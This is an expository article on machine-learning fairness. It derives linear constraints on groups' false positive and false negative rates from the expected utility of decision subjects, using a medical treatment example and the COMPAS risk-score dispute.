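# Deriving group fairness constraints on error rates from the expected utility of individual decisions

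## Errors, their costs and the criteria of group fairness

Group fairness is a family of statistical standards for decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan, release them before trial or treat them in hospital. Each standard requires one average, for example the share of applicants who get a loan, to be the same for different groups, such as men and women. Researchers in educational testing used similar standards in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning. Computer scientists began studying the subject in earnest around 2016, when some US courts were already using software to predict who would reoffend.

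There are many standards of group fairness, and they conflict. One way to choose among them is to start from how a decision affects the person it concerns. A yes-or-no decision can be wrong in two ways, and each kind of error has a cost for someone. Requiring the average cost per member to be the same in two groups puts a condition on the groups' error rates. Deriving that condition takes a few terms, which are easiest to learn from an example.

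### Four outcomes and their payoffs

Take a recommendation to treat an illness. The true state Y is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not. The decision D is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. Suppose that every patient follows the recommendation, so that recommendation and decision coincide. There are then four possible outcomes, and each has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for the patient:

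| | Ill (Y = 1) | Healthy (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated (D = 1) | correct treatment: v11 = −1 | false positive: v10 = −1 |
| Not treated (D = 0) | false negative: v01 = −5 | correctly left alone: v00 = 0 |

The first digit after the v is the decision and the second is the true state. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) uses a payoff matrix of this kind to describe how decisions affect decision subjects, the people being decided about. Here the numbers describe a treatment that causes any patient 1 unit of discomfort and removes all the harm of the illness, which is 5 units if untreated. The unit is arbitrary, and two groups that fare equally well will still do so if all four payoffs are doubled or increased by 10.

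The cost of an error is the payoff the person would have received from the right decision minus the payoff they actually received. A false negative has a cost of c_FN = v11 − v01 = −1 − (−5) = 4, which is four times the cost of a false positive, c_FP = v00 − v10 = 0 − (−1) = 1.

The two costs need not both be positive. If D = 1 means granting a loan and Y = 1 means being able to repay it, a false positive is a loan to someone who will default. The bank loses money on the loan, but the borrower may still benefit from it, in which case c_FP is negative for the borrower. The sign of c_FP can therefore depend on whose utility is used in the matrix.

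Expected utility is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For a single patient, the probabilities express uncertainty about the illness. For a group, the weights are the shares of members in the four cells, so the expected utility is the mean payoff per member.

### Base rates and error rates

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. The illness affects 500 people in A and 200 in B. A group's base rate, π, is the share of its members with Y = 1, so π is 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B.

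The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people who receive the treatment anyway. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill people who go without it. Suppose the recommendation is equally good at its job in both groups, with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1. The counts are then:

| | Ill, treated | Ill, not treated (missed cases) | Healthy, treated (false alarms) | Healthy, not treated |
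|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 | 50 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B | 180 | 20 | 160 | 640 |

Both groups have the same error rates, but the mix of errors differs. Group A has 50 missed cases and 100 false alarms, or two false alarms for every missed case. Group B has 20 missed cases and 160 false alarms, or eight for every missed case. This difference is due entirely to the base rate, since Group B has fewer ill people who could be missed and more healthy people who could be falsely flagged.

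The mean payoff in group A is (450·(−1) + 50·(−5) + 100·(−1) + 400·0)/1,000 = −0.8. The same calculation gives −0.44 for group B. Most of the difference arises because members of A are ill more often, so they would be worse off on average than members of B even with flawless recommendations. A comparison of the payoff lost to errors has to exclude this part.

### Five criteria

The criteria that matter most below compare shares of people across groups. In the formulas, P(X | Z) is the share of people fitting description Z who also fit description X. The variable A is a person's group (group A in the example is one of its values), and a and b are any two groups.

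Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires equal shares of each group to receive D = 1:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

The recommendations in the example violate demographic parity, since 55% of A and 34% of B receive treatment. Perfect recommendations would violate it too, because 50% of A and 20% of B are ill. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) criticized the criterion for this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also objected that a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group.

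As replacements they proposed two criteria that take the true state into account. Equal opportunity requires that, among people with Y = 1, the same share of each group miss out on D = 1:

P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

Equal false negative rates are equivalent to equal true positive rates, the form Hardt and colleagues used, because the true positive rate is 1 − FNR. In their lending example, people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. The criterion does not constrain lending decisions for people who would default.

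Equalized odds extends the requirement to both states, so that groups must have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The treatment example satisfies it exactly, and so would any perfect recommendation.

Predictive parity turns the condition round. Among people who receive D = 1, the same share of each group must in fact have Y = 1:

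P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = b)

That share is the positive predictive value. It is 82% in group A (450 out of 550) and 53% in group B (180 out of 340), so a member of B who is told "treat" has much less reason to believe they are ill than a member of A who is told the same.

Calibration applies to a predicted probability, before anyone has turned it into a yes or a no. Among people to whom the prediction assigns probability p, a share p must have Y = 1, in every group:

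P(Y = 1 | prediction = p, A = a) = p, for every p and every group a

Chouldechova (2017) pointed out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated prediction can fail predictive parity, although the two criteria look similar. Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose probability of illness exceeds 0.5. If the treated patients mostly have a probability of 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in the other, then about 60% of those in the first group are ill and about 90% of those in the second, even though every probability was accurate.

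A constraint is linear in the error rates if it requires a weighted sum of the rates, with fixed weights, to equal a constant. Equal opportunity between groups A and B is the linear constraint FNR_A − FNR_B = 0. Statistical parity is also linear for given base rates, because the share of a group that receives D = 1 is π·(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)·FPR. Predictive parity is not linear, because the predictive value is a fraction with error rates in its denominator, and setting two such fractions equal produces products of one group's rates with the other's.

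Linear constraints are easy to work with. Hardt and colleagues adjusted an existing yes-or-no predictor to minimise expected loss while satisfying equalized odds. Because the loss and the constraints are linear, the problem is a linear program, a routine type of optimisation problem, with only four variables.

### The COMPAS dispute

Most of the modern literature on these criteria refers back to one quarrel. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an investigation of COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. Reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was under arrest again within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted everything from 5 upwards as "higher risk". With D = 1 for that label and Y = 1 for a new arrest, the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed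 the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* work out as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared error rates and found that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher-risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black ones to have had a low score. Northpointe compared predictive values and held that the score was unbiased, because a higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by the independent critics Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also rejected the charge of bias. Chouldechova reports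 that they tested COMPAS for calibration and that it passed.

Some of the dispute was about data and cutoffs, but little of that changes the finding that error rates were unequal. Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as "higher risk" inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that when only high scores were counted, the disparity grew from about double to triple. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) later reported a more serious problem, a processing error that had left too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This surplus distorts the predictive values but barely affects the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not, and so does not depend on the proportion between the two groups.

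The two kinds of measure are easy to mix up. In its first reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that COMPAS had misclassified 45% of Black higher-risk defendants. The correct share is 37%, or 805 of the 2,174 Black defendants rated higher-risk. ProPublica's 45% is 805 divided by 1,795, the number of Black defendants with no new arrest.

Both sides were therefore right in their main comparison, and both used the same defendants. Northpointe could not have satisfied everyone by changing the score. Chouldechova and, independently, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the two kinds of criteria cannot both hold when base rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction, so someone has to choose between them.

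Northpointe dismissed the error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". This objection has some merit, because a judge sees the label but not the outcome, and so needs to know the chance of rearrest given the label. Hellman (2020) likewise writes in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal predictive accuracy bears on what one ought to believe about a person with a given score. ProPublica took the side of the defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of a wrong label. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's, and the law professor Danielle Citron, who said that due process exists to protect people from false accusation.

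These are reasons to care about a measure, but they don't show that fairness consists in making it equal across groups. Citron's point, for instance, makes false positives bad wherever they occur, but it doesn't settle how much a gap in false positives matters compared with a gap in false negatives, or whether having fewer of one could compensate a group for having more of the other. The textbook chapter *Classification* comes closer when it defends equal error rates by asking who is harmed by misclassification. But an error rate measures how often errors occur, not how much harm each one does. A defendant whom the court wrongly labels high risk may spend months in jail, while one whom it wrongly labels low risk goes home and presumably benefits from the error.

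Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative in such settings costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive, but uses them only to question a proposal for a higher cutoff. More generally, Wilms and Heitz (2026) object in *Fairness vs Performance* that the standard measures give a positive decision the same value for everybody, although a medical treatment may help a patient who has the disease and harm one who does not.

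A derivation from utility is meant to fill this gap by obtaining the weights on the false positive rate and the false negative rate from the payoffs. In the treatment example, equalized odds holds exactly, yet group A has more of the errors that cost 4 and group B has more of the errors that cost 1. The rates alone don't determine which group is worse served.

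## From one person's payoffs to a decision threshold

The two error costs already settle a smaller question: how likely an illness has to be before treatment is worthwhile for one particular patient. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, given everything the doctor knows. The expected utilities are

treatment: p·v11 + (1 − p)·v10

no treatment: p·v01 + (1 − p)·v00

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one, and collecting the terms that belong to the same true state, gives the advantage of treatment:

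p·(v11 − v01) − (1 − p)·(v00 − v10) = p·c_FN − (1 − p)·c_FP

Treatment is the better choice whenever this is positive. As long as c_FN + c_FP is positive, that happens exactly when p exceeds the decision threshold

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

In the treatment example, c_FP is 1 and c_FN is 4, so p* = 0.2. A patient with a 30% chance of being ill has an expected utility of −1 with treatment and −1.5 without it, so the patient should be treated. At 10%, the expected utilities are −1 and −0.5, so the patient should not be treated. At 20%, both are −1, so the two choices are equally good.

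A threshold this low means treating many people who are probably healthy. Similarly, Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. Medicine's version of the formula is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill (c_FN) and H is the net harm of treating someone who is not (c_FP).

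Written that way, the formula shows that only the ratio of the two costs matters. If both errors were ten times as bad, p* would still be 0.2. Elkan points out that changing the unit or the zero point of the payoffs leaves every decision unchanged. Adding the same amount to both payoffs for a single true state also changes no decision. If the illness also did 3 units of damage that no treatment could prevent, v11 would fall to −4 and v01 to −8, but their difference would still be 4.

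A payoff matrix can give the right decision threshold and still be wrong for other purposes. Elkan's example is the cost matrix published with a dataset on German credit applicants. It assigns the bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan objects that a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so the two kinds of refusal cannot have different costs. In a corrected matrix, a repaid loan earns 1, a default loses 5, and either refusal counts as 0. The threshold is the same under both matrices, with the bank lending (D = 1) when the probability of repayment (Y = 1) is at least 5/6. But the original matrix gives the wrong differences in total payoff. Four repaid loans earn the bank 4 units, while one repaid loan, one default and one refusal of each kind lose it 4 units in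 total. The difference is 8, but the original matrix gives 6. Comparing groups requires these differences to be correct, because groups differ in their mix of true states.

The derivation also depends on several assumptions that Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) list in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*: the probability is accurate, the costs are the same for everyone, the decision-maker is risk-neutral, there is enough treatment for everyone, and treating one person does not change the payoffs of others. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the payoffs must not depend on p. This assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot, because the calculation then counts the risk of the event twice. If only one of the two errors has a positive cost, no threshold is needed. For example, a borrower who gains even from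 a loan they will default on is better off with the loan at every p.

### Following a recommendation or ignoring it

Many people never learn p. They get a yes-or-no recommendation, which they are free to ignore. Suppose a patient knows their group's base rate and the recommendation's error rates. They can follow the recommendation, or ignore it and either always or never have the treatment.

Compared with never having the treatment, following changes the outcome only for people who are told "treat". The ill among them, a share π(1 − FNR) of the group, each gain c_FN. The healthy among them, a share (1 − π)FPR, each lose c_FP. Following is therefore better than "never treat" if

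π(1 − FNR)·c_FN > (1 − π)FPR·c_FP

Compared with always having the treatment, following changes the outcome only for people who are told "don't treat". Healthy people are spared a useless treatment and ill people miss one they need, so following is better than "always treat" if

(1 − π)(1 − FPR)·c_FP > π·FNR·c_FN

Both conditions are linear in the error rates, with weights that depend on the base rate and the costs. (Doing the opposite of the recommendation is also possible, but it is worse than both defaults whenever following is better than both.)

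The conditions are equivalent to the threshold rule. Dividing the "never treat" condition by the share of people told "treat" gives P(Y = 1 | D = 1) > p*. Dividing the "always treat" condition by the share told "don't treat" gives P(Y = 1 | D = 0) < p*. In group A, 82% of those told "treat" are ill, compared with 11% of those told "don't treat". In group B, the figures are 53% and 3%. In both groups, the first figure is above the 20% threshold and the second is below it, so everyone has reason to follow the recommendation.

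Economists who study how one party's information steers another's choices call such inequalities obedience constraints. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same division to show that a rational receiver will comply when these constraints hold. The constraints are less restrictive than they look, because any test is equivalent to some set of recommendations that its receiver has reason to obey, a result that *The Design and Price of Influence* (2024) credits to Bergemann and Morris.

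How much the recommendation is worth depends on what people would do without it. These are the average costs of errors per member of each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the recommendation | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Never treat | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Always treat | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gain over the better default | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The recommendation is worth almost three times as much to group B as to group A, even though the error rates are identical. Half of group A is ill, far above the 20% threshold, so its members could do fairly well if all of them were treated. Group B's base rate is exactly at the threshold, where treating everyone is as bad as treating no one. A recommendation with these error rates is worth the most at this base rate.

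Medical researchers make the same comparison using net benefit, which is the share of patients who are true positives minus p*/(1 − p*) times the share who are false positives. For group B it is 0.18 − 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.14, and multiplying by c_FN gives the 0.56 in the table. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which concerns screening for opioid misuse, counts a classifier as clinically valuable only when its net benefit exceeds that of both "treat all" and "treat none".

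Now suppose the false negative rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in both groups. Following the recommendation then gives B an expected loss of 0.40 per person, still half the loss from either default. For A, the expected loss is 0.70, compared with only 0.50 from always having the treatment, so members of A should disregard a "don't treat" even though the recommendation satisfies equalized odds.

### When people don't comply

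If the members of A ignore the recommendation and all take the treatment, their actual false negative rate is 0 and their actual false positive rate is 1, whatever the recommendation's error rates are. Only the error rates of the final decisions affect anyone's welfare.

In the simplest case a share k of each true state complies, and the compliers are a random selection from that state. If FNR₀ is the false negative rate among people who decide without the recommendation, the rate that the group experiences is

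k·FNR + (1 − k)·FNR₀

and the false positive rate mixes in the same way. Go back to the original recommendation, with an FNR of 0.1 and an FPR of 0.2, and suppose that people who don't comply never have the treatment. If 90% of A and 60% of B comply, the experienced false negative rates are 0.19 and 0.46, and the false positive rates are 0.18 and 0.12. Identical recommendations have produced a gap of 27 percentage points in missed cases.

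Such differences can have many causes. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that clinicians and patients weigh the two errors differently, which gives them different thresholds. Others may want the treatment but be unable to get it. In *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Zhou gives the example of people who don't use incentives for healthy food because no shop near them sells it. Zhou compares this to clinical trials in which patients don't take the medication, since a recommendation only changes the probability of treatment.

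Often an official, rather than the decision subject, chooses whether to comply. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a study of Kentucky bail decisions in which judges were more likely to override a risk tool's recommendation for Black defendants than for otherwise similar white ones. In Virginia, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Judges often depart from the advice even where there is no such pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, in which judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool, and this held across race and gender.

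Ge and colleagues show how recommendations that are fair on their own can make decisions less fair when people follow them selectively. Suppose that a lender working alone accepts 50% of creditworthy women and 60% of creditworthy men, and that an algorithm would accept 80% of both. If the lender follows the algorithm only for men, the gap grows from 10 points to 30. An algorithm that accepted 55% of both would narrow the gap to 5 points, whether the lender followed it only for men or only for women. They prove that recommendations cannot widen the gap, whichever of them the human follows, if they meet three conditions: their own gap is no larger than the human's, they treat every type of person in the worse-off group at least as favourably as the human would, and they treat every type in the better-off group no more favourably than the human would. Sometimes no recommendations can meet these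 conditions, satisfy equal opportunity and be at least as accurate as the human.

They tried the idea on Virginia sentencing data, simulating 170 judges and assuming that each would comply with a new algorithm in the same pattern as with the state's actual tool. An algorithm that satisfied equal opportunity on its own improved fairness on average but worsened it for 14% of the judges. One designed to withstand any pattern of compliance worsened it negligibly for two judges. The assumption about compliance is strong, but the robust algorithm's guarantee doesn't depend on it.

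This supports the claim in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, not of a prediction. A constraint on error rates should apply to the decisions people end up with. It applies to the recommendation only if everyone follows it or we know how they depart from it.

### One threshold for everybody

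Each follow-or-ignore condition compares a group with its own default. Neither condition connects A's error rates to B's, so neither is a fairness constraint. Taking the view of someone who decides for the whole population and cares about the total doesn't connect them either.

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, work this out for a court that detains or releases defendants before trial. Let D = 1 be detention and Y = 1 a violent crime if released. Preventing a crime is worth 1 and detaining anyone costs c, a number between 0 and 1. The average utility is then E[D·Y − c·D], where E stands for the average over all defendants. Since the court knows only the probability p of each defendant's crime, this equals

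E[D·(p − c)]

Every defendant adds a separate term to the average, so the average is largest when each term is as large as possible. This means detaining a defendant if p is above c and releasing them if p is below c. The same c applies to everybody, so group membership can matter only as evidence about p. In the notation used here, c_FP is c and c_FN is 1 − c, so c is p*.

*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives a single threshold from a general payoff matrix and notes that this threshold does not ensure fairness between groups. Replacing the decision-maker's utility with that of the decision subjects does not ensure it either. A doctor who cares only about the sum of the patients' own payoffs will use a threshold of 0.2 for both A and B, because the sum does not depend on how payoffs are distributed among patients.

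### Why one threshold produces unequal error rates

It may seem that holding everybody to one standard should at least make error rates similar. It generally doesn't. Suppose that a clinic knows the accurate probability of illness for every patient in three groups of 1,000. Groups A and B have their old base rates of 50% and 20%, and group C, also at 20%, is new. In A and B a patient's probability is either 0.1 or 0.6. In C the available tests are less informative, and it is either 0.15 or 0.65. The clinic treats everyone above 0.2:

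| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients below the threshold | 200 at 0.1 | 800 at 0.1 | 900 at 0.15 |
| Patients above the threshold | 800 at 0.6 | 200 at 0.6 | 100 at 0.65 |
| Ill patients who go untreated | 20 of 500 | 80 of 200 | 135 of 200 |
| False negative rate | 4% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Healthy patients who get treatment | 320 of 500 | 80 of 800 | 35 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 64% | 10% | 4.4% |

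Everyone in A and B faced the same standard. The false positive rate is more than six times as high in A only because more of its members, including more of its healthy members, have a probability of 0.6. B and C show that equal base rates would not remove the problem, because error rates also depend on how the probabilities spread around their average.

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a rule applies one standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose probability is close to the threshold, but error rates average over everybody. Confusing the two can even reverse a finding of discrimination. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which the usual statistics suggest that police searches are biased against red drivers, although officers search blue drivers when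 the chance of finding something is at least 25% and red drivers only when it is at least 30%.

In real data, a single threshold can produce very different error rates across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues took 3,377 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County records, estimated each one's risk of rearrest for a violent crime within two years, and applied the single threshold that would detain 30% of them. It would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants with no such rearrest, it would detain 32% and 14%. Equalising these rates would require different thresholds for the two groups, which would lower total utility.

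Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a gap in error rates is more informative about the distribution of risk than about the quality of decisions. Their most telling evidence is that making predictions worse can close the gap. Using the Broward data, they combined low-risk and high-risk Black defendants in larger and larger batches and gave everyone in a batch the same average score. With the detention threshold fixed at 25%, the false positive rate of Black defendants fell to that of white defendants only when the scores were barely better than chance at predicting who would reoffend. The Black defendants still detained at that point were detained by bad luck rather than because they posed the highest risk.

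This is a strong argument against treating unequal error rates as proof of a double standard, but a much weaker defence of the inequality itself, because the distribution of risk depends partly on what the decision-maker has chosen to measure, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. In the example, group C does badly because its tests are poor, and a clinic that judges fairness only by whether it applies a single threshold has no reason to regard that as unfair to C.

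Error rates are also a poor guide to which group loses more from errors. With c_FN = 4 and c_FP = 1, the average loss from errors is 0.40 per person in both group A and group B, although their error rates are very different. This equality is a coincidence of the numbers. The loss is 0.575 per person in group C, which has the same base rate and threshold as B. Maximising total utility produces all three figures but gives no reason to prefer equal ones.

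A fairness constraint therefore needs a further premise about how utility should be shared. The single threshold can serve as that premise, and *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) defines fair decisions as those that apply one threshold to everyone's true probability. This premise holds everyone to the same standard but doesn't constrain how losses are distributed. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a social planner, separate from the decision-maker, who considers the average utility of the decision subjects in each group. An egalitarian planner wants the differences between those averages to be small, while a Rawlsian planner wants the lowest average to be as high as possible.

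Either planner also has to decide which utility to compare. In the original treatment example, the mean payoffs of A and B differ by 0.36, and 0.30 of that difference would remain even if every recommendation were correct. An egalitarian who compares total payoffs would count that 0.30 against the recommendation, and could reduce it only by making more mistakes about group B.

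## From individual payoffs to a linear constraint on error rates

A planner who compares the average payoffs of two groups needs to know how each average depends on the error rates. The planner can derive this in a few lines from the payoff matrix and the share of people in each of its four cells.

### A group's expected utility

Ill patients who get the treatment make up π(1 − FNR) of a group. Working out the other three shares in the same way and multiplying each by its payoff gives the group's expected utility, where V is the payoff of a member:

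E[V] = π(1 − FNR)·v11 + π·FNR·v01 + (1 − π)(1 − FPR)·v00 + (1 − π)·FPR·v10

Collecting the terms that belong to the same true state turns this into

E[V] = π·[v11 − FNR·(v11 − v01)] + (1 − π)·[v00 − FPR·(v00 − v10)]

The differences in round brackets are the costs of the two errors. Substituting c_FN and c_FP and multiplying out gives

E[V] = π·v11 + (1 − π)·v00 − π·c_FN·FNR − (1 − π)·c_FP·FPR

The first two terms add up to the group's average payoff if every decision were right. For a given payoff matrix, they depend only on the base rate, so we call their sum the base-rate term. The last two terms subtract the expected error cost, which is the average payoff lost to errors per member.

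For the original treatment recommendation, with an FNR of 0.1 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, the terms are:

| | Group A (π = 0.5) | Group B (π = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate term | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Cost of false negatives | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Cost of false positives | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Expected error cost | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Expected utility | −0.80 | −0.44 |

Equalized odds holds here, yet members of A lose 0.06 more to errors on average.

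The same total can also be built up person by person, from the advantage of treatment that settled the decision threshold, p·c_FN − (1 − p)·c_FP. A group's expected utility is what it would get if nobody had the treatment, plus this advantage for everyone who does have it, averaged over the whole group:

E[V] = π·v01 + (1 − π)·v00 + E[D·(p·c_FN − (1 − p)·c_FP)]

For group A this is −2.5 + 1.7 = −0.8, as before. The group average is therefore linear in the individual decisions as well as in the error rates. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) calls a measure of disparity linear if it is a weighted sum of each person's chance of receiving D = 1, with weights that do not depend on the decision rule. The difference between two groups' expected utilities has this form, apart from a constant.

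### Setting two groups equal

Suppose that the payoff matrix is the same for groups A and B, and write C for a group's expected error cost. Their expected utilities are equal if

π_A·v11 + (1 − π_A)·v00 − C_A = π_B·v11 + (1 − π_B)·v00 − C_B

Moving the error costs to the left and everything else to the right gives

C_A − C_B = (π_A − π_B)·(v11 − v00)

If the base rates are equal, the right-hand side is zero. Both groups then have the same π on the left as well, so the condition depends only on the error-rate gaps. With ΔFNR for the false negative rate of A minus that of B, and ΔFPR likewise, it becomes

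π·c_FN·ΔFNR + (1 − π)·c_FP·ΔFPR = 0

Equal expected utility is therefore a linear constraint on error rates, with weights determined by the payoffs and the base rate.

The constraint is a single equation in two gaps, so the gaps can be nonzero as long as they offset each other. With a base rate of 0.5 and costs of 4 and 1, the equation is 2·ΔFNR + 0.5·ΔFPR = 0. A gap of one percentage point in false negatives offsets a gap of four points in false positives in the other direction. For example, another group of 1,000 people, half of them ill, might have an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 40%. It would have 25 missed cases where group A has 50, and 200 false alarms where A has 100. Having 25 fewer missed cases lowers its total loss by 100 units, and the 100 extra false alarms raise it by the same amount, so both groups lose 0.30 per member.

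A one-point gap in FNR offsets a gap of π·c_FN / ((1 − π)·c_FP) points in FPR. This rate depends on the base rate because only someone who is ill can receive a false negative. If two groups both have a base rate of 0.2, a point of FNR affects two people in every 1,000 and a point of FPR affects eight. That offsets the four-to-one cost ratio, so the gaps trade one for one, as they do whenever the base rate equals the decision threshold. If c_FP is negative, as it may be for borrowers, the gaps must have the same sign, so the group that has a larger share of its creditworthy applicants refused must also have a larger share of its future defaulters accepted.

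Equalized odds requires both gaps to be zero, which happens at only one point on this line, so it rules out the offsetting that the utility constraint allows. This offsetting may not compensate a group, because the members who gain are not the ones who lose. For example, a lower miss rate among the ill does not benefit the additional healthy patients who undergo a useless treatment.

With more than two groups, it is enough to compare each of the others with one reference group, so there is one fewer equation than there are groups. Gupta and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between all pairs of groups. This sum is zero exactly when all the equations hold, and it can also be used to rank decision rules that fall short of equality.

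### A tolerance turns the line into a band

Error rates come from finite samples, so exact equality is too much to ask. Allowing the two groups' average costs to differ by up to ε gives

|π·c_FN·ΔFNR + (1 − π)·c_FP·ΔFPR| ≤ ε

On a graph with one gap on each axis, this is a band around the original line. Baumann and colleagues use the same absolute difference in expected utility to measure how far a decision rule is from equality. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, use a one-sided version that counts only a disadvantage to the protected group. This removes one edge of the band, because the protected group may do better by any amount. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) writes group fairness measures as rate constraints, each with an upper limit. The two-sided band amounts to two such constraints.

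The tolerance ε has the same unit as the payoffs. With ε = 0.05, a base rate of 0.5, and costs of 4 for a false negative and 1 for a false positive, the false negative rates may differ by up to 2.5 points if the false positive rates are equal. If the false negative rates are equal, the false positive rates may differ by up to 10 points. But a small ε does not guarantee that either gap is small, because gaps in opposite directions can offset each other. For example, the constraint still holds if one group's false negative rate is 10 points higher and its false positive rate is 40 points lower.

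More commonly, the tolerance is set on the rates themselves. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes as canonical a set-up that minimises a loss with separate weights for false negatives and false positives, subject to equal false negative rates. The costs of errors therefore affect the loss but not the fairness constraint. As a practical relaxation, the paper suggests that a model's predicted recidivism rates should not differ between racial groups by more than 5 percent. For equalized odds, Zeng and colleagues let neither of the two gaps exceed a limit δ, so the permitted gaps form a square around the origin instead of a band. With δ = 0.05 and the numbers above, expected error costs can differ by up to 0.125 inside the square. False negatives account for four fifths of that maximum because the square allows the same gap for both errors, although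 a false negative costs four times as much.

Fadina and Schmidt object to tolerances on probabilities for this reason. They prove that if the groups differ at all in their probabilities of a correct D = 1 or a correct D = 0, some payoff matrix makes the difference in expected utility arbitrarily large. This is of limited concern because the unit of utility is arbitrary, and multiplying every payoff by 1,000 also multiplies any difference by 1,000. Their more useful companion result bounds the protected group's disadvantage. If the groups' probabilities of a correct D = 1, of a correct D = 0 and of D = 1 overall each differ by at most δ, and K bounds the relevant differences between payoffs, then the disadvantage is at most 3δK. In the treatment example K is 5, so if each probability differs between the groups by at most one percentage point, the disadvantage is at most 0.15.

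### What changes when base rates differ

When base rates are unequal, the right-hand side of the general condition is not zero. In the treatment example it is (0.5 − 0.2)·(−1 − 0) = −0.30, the difference in expected utility between the groups that would remain even if every recommendation were correct. For the condition to hold, A's expected loss from errors would have to be 0.30 lower than B's, which is impossible while B's is only 0.24.

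The condition also depends on harm that no decision can affect. If the illness does 3 further units of untreatable damage, the error costs stay the same, but v11 − v00 falls from −1 to −4 and the required difference grows to 1.20. If A's decisions were perfect, B would have to make enough errors to reach that figure, for instance by missing every ill patient and treating half of the healthy ones.

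Fadina and Schmidt encounter a milder version of this problem in an example about college admission. A college admits 80% of applicants from each of two groups. Of those admitted, 90% of the standard group and 70% of the protected group complete their degree. A completed degree is worth an illustrative $170,000, and every other outcome is worth nothing. The protected group therefore receives $27,200 less per applicant on average. If the college admitted every applicant from the protected group and still admitted 80% of the standard group, with the same completion rates, a difference of $3,400 would remain. Equality becomes possible if places are limited, so that admitting more of one group means admitting fewer of the other. With 1,000 places for 1,250 applicants, 250 of them from the protected group, the college would have to admit about 97% of that group and 76% of the standard group. Fadina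 and Schmidt conclude that it is better to raise the completion rate, which is sensible, but a constraint on admissions cannot do this.

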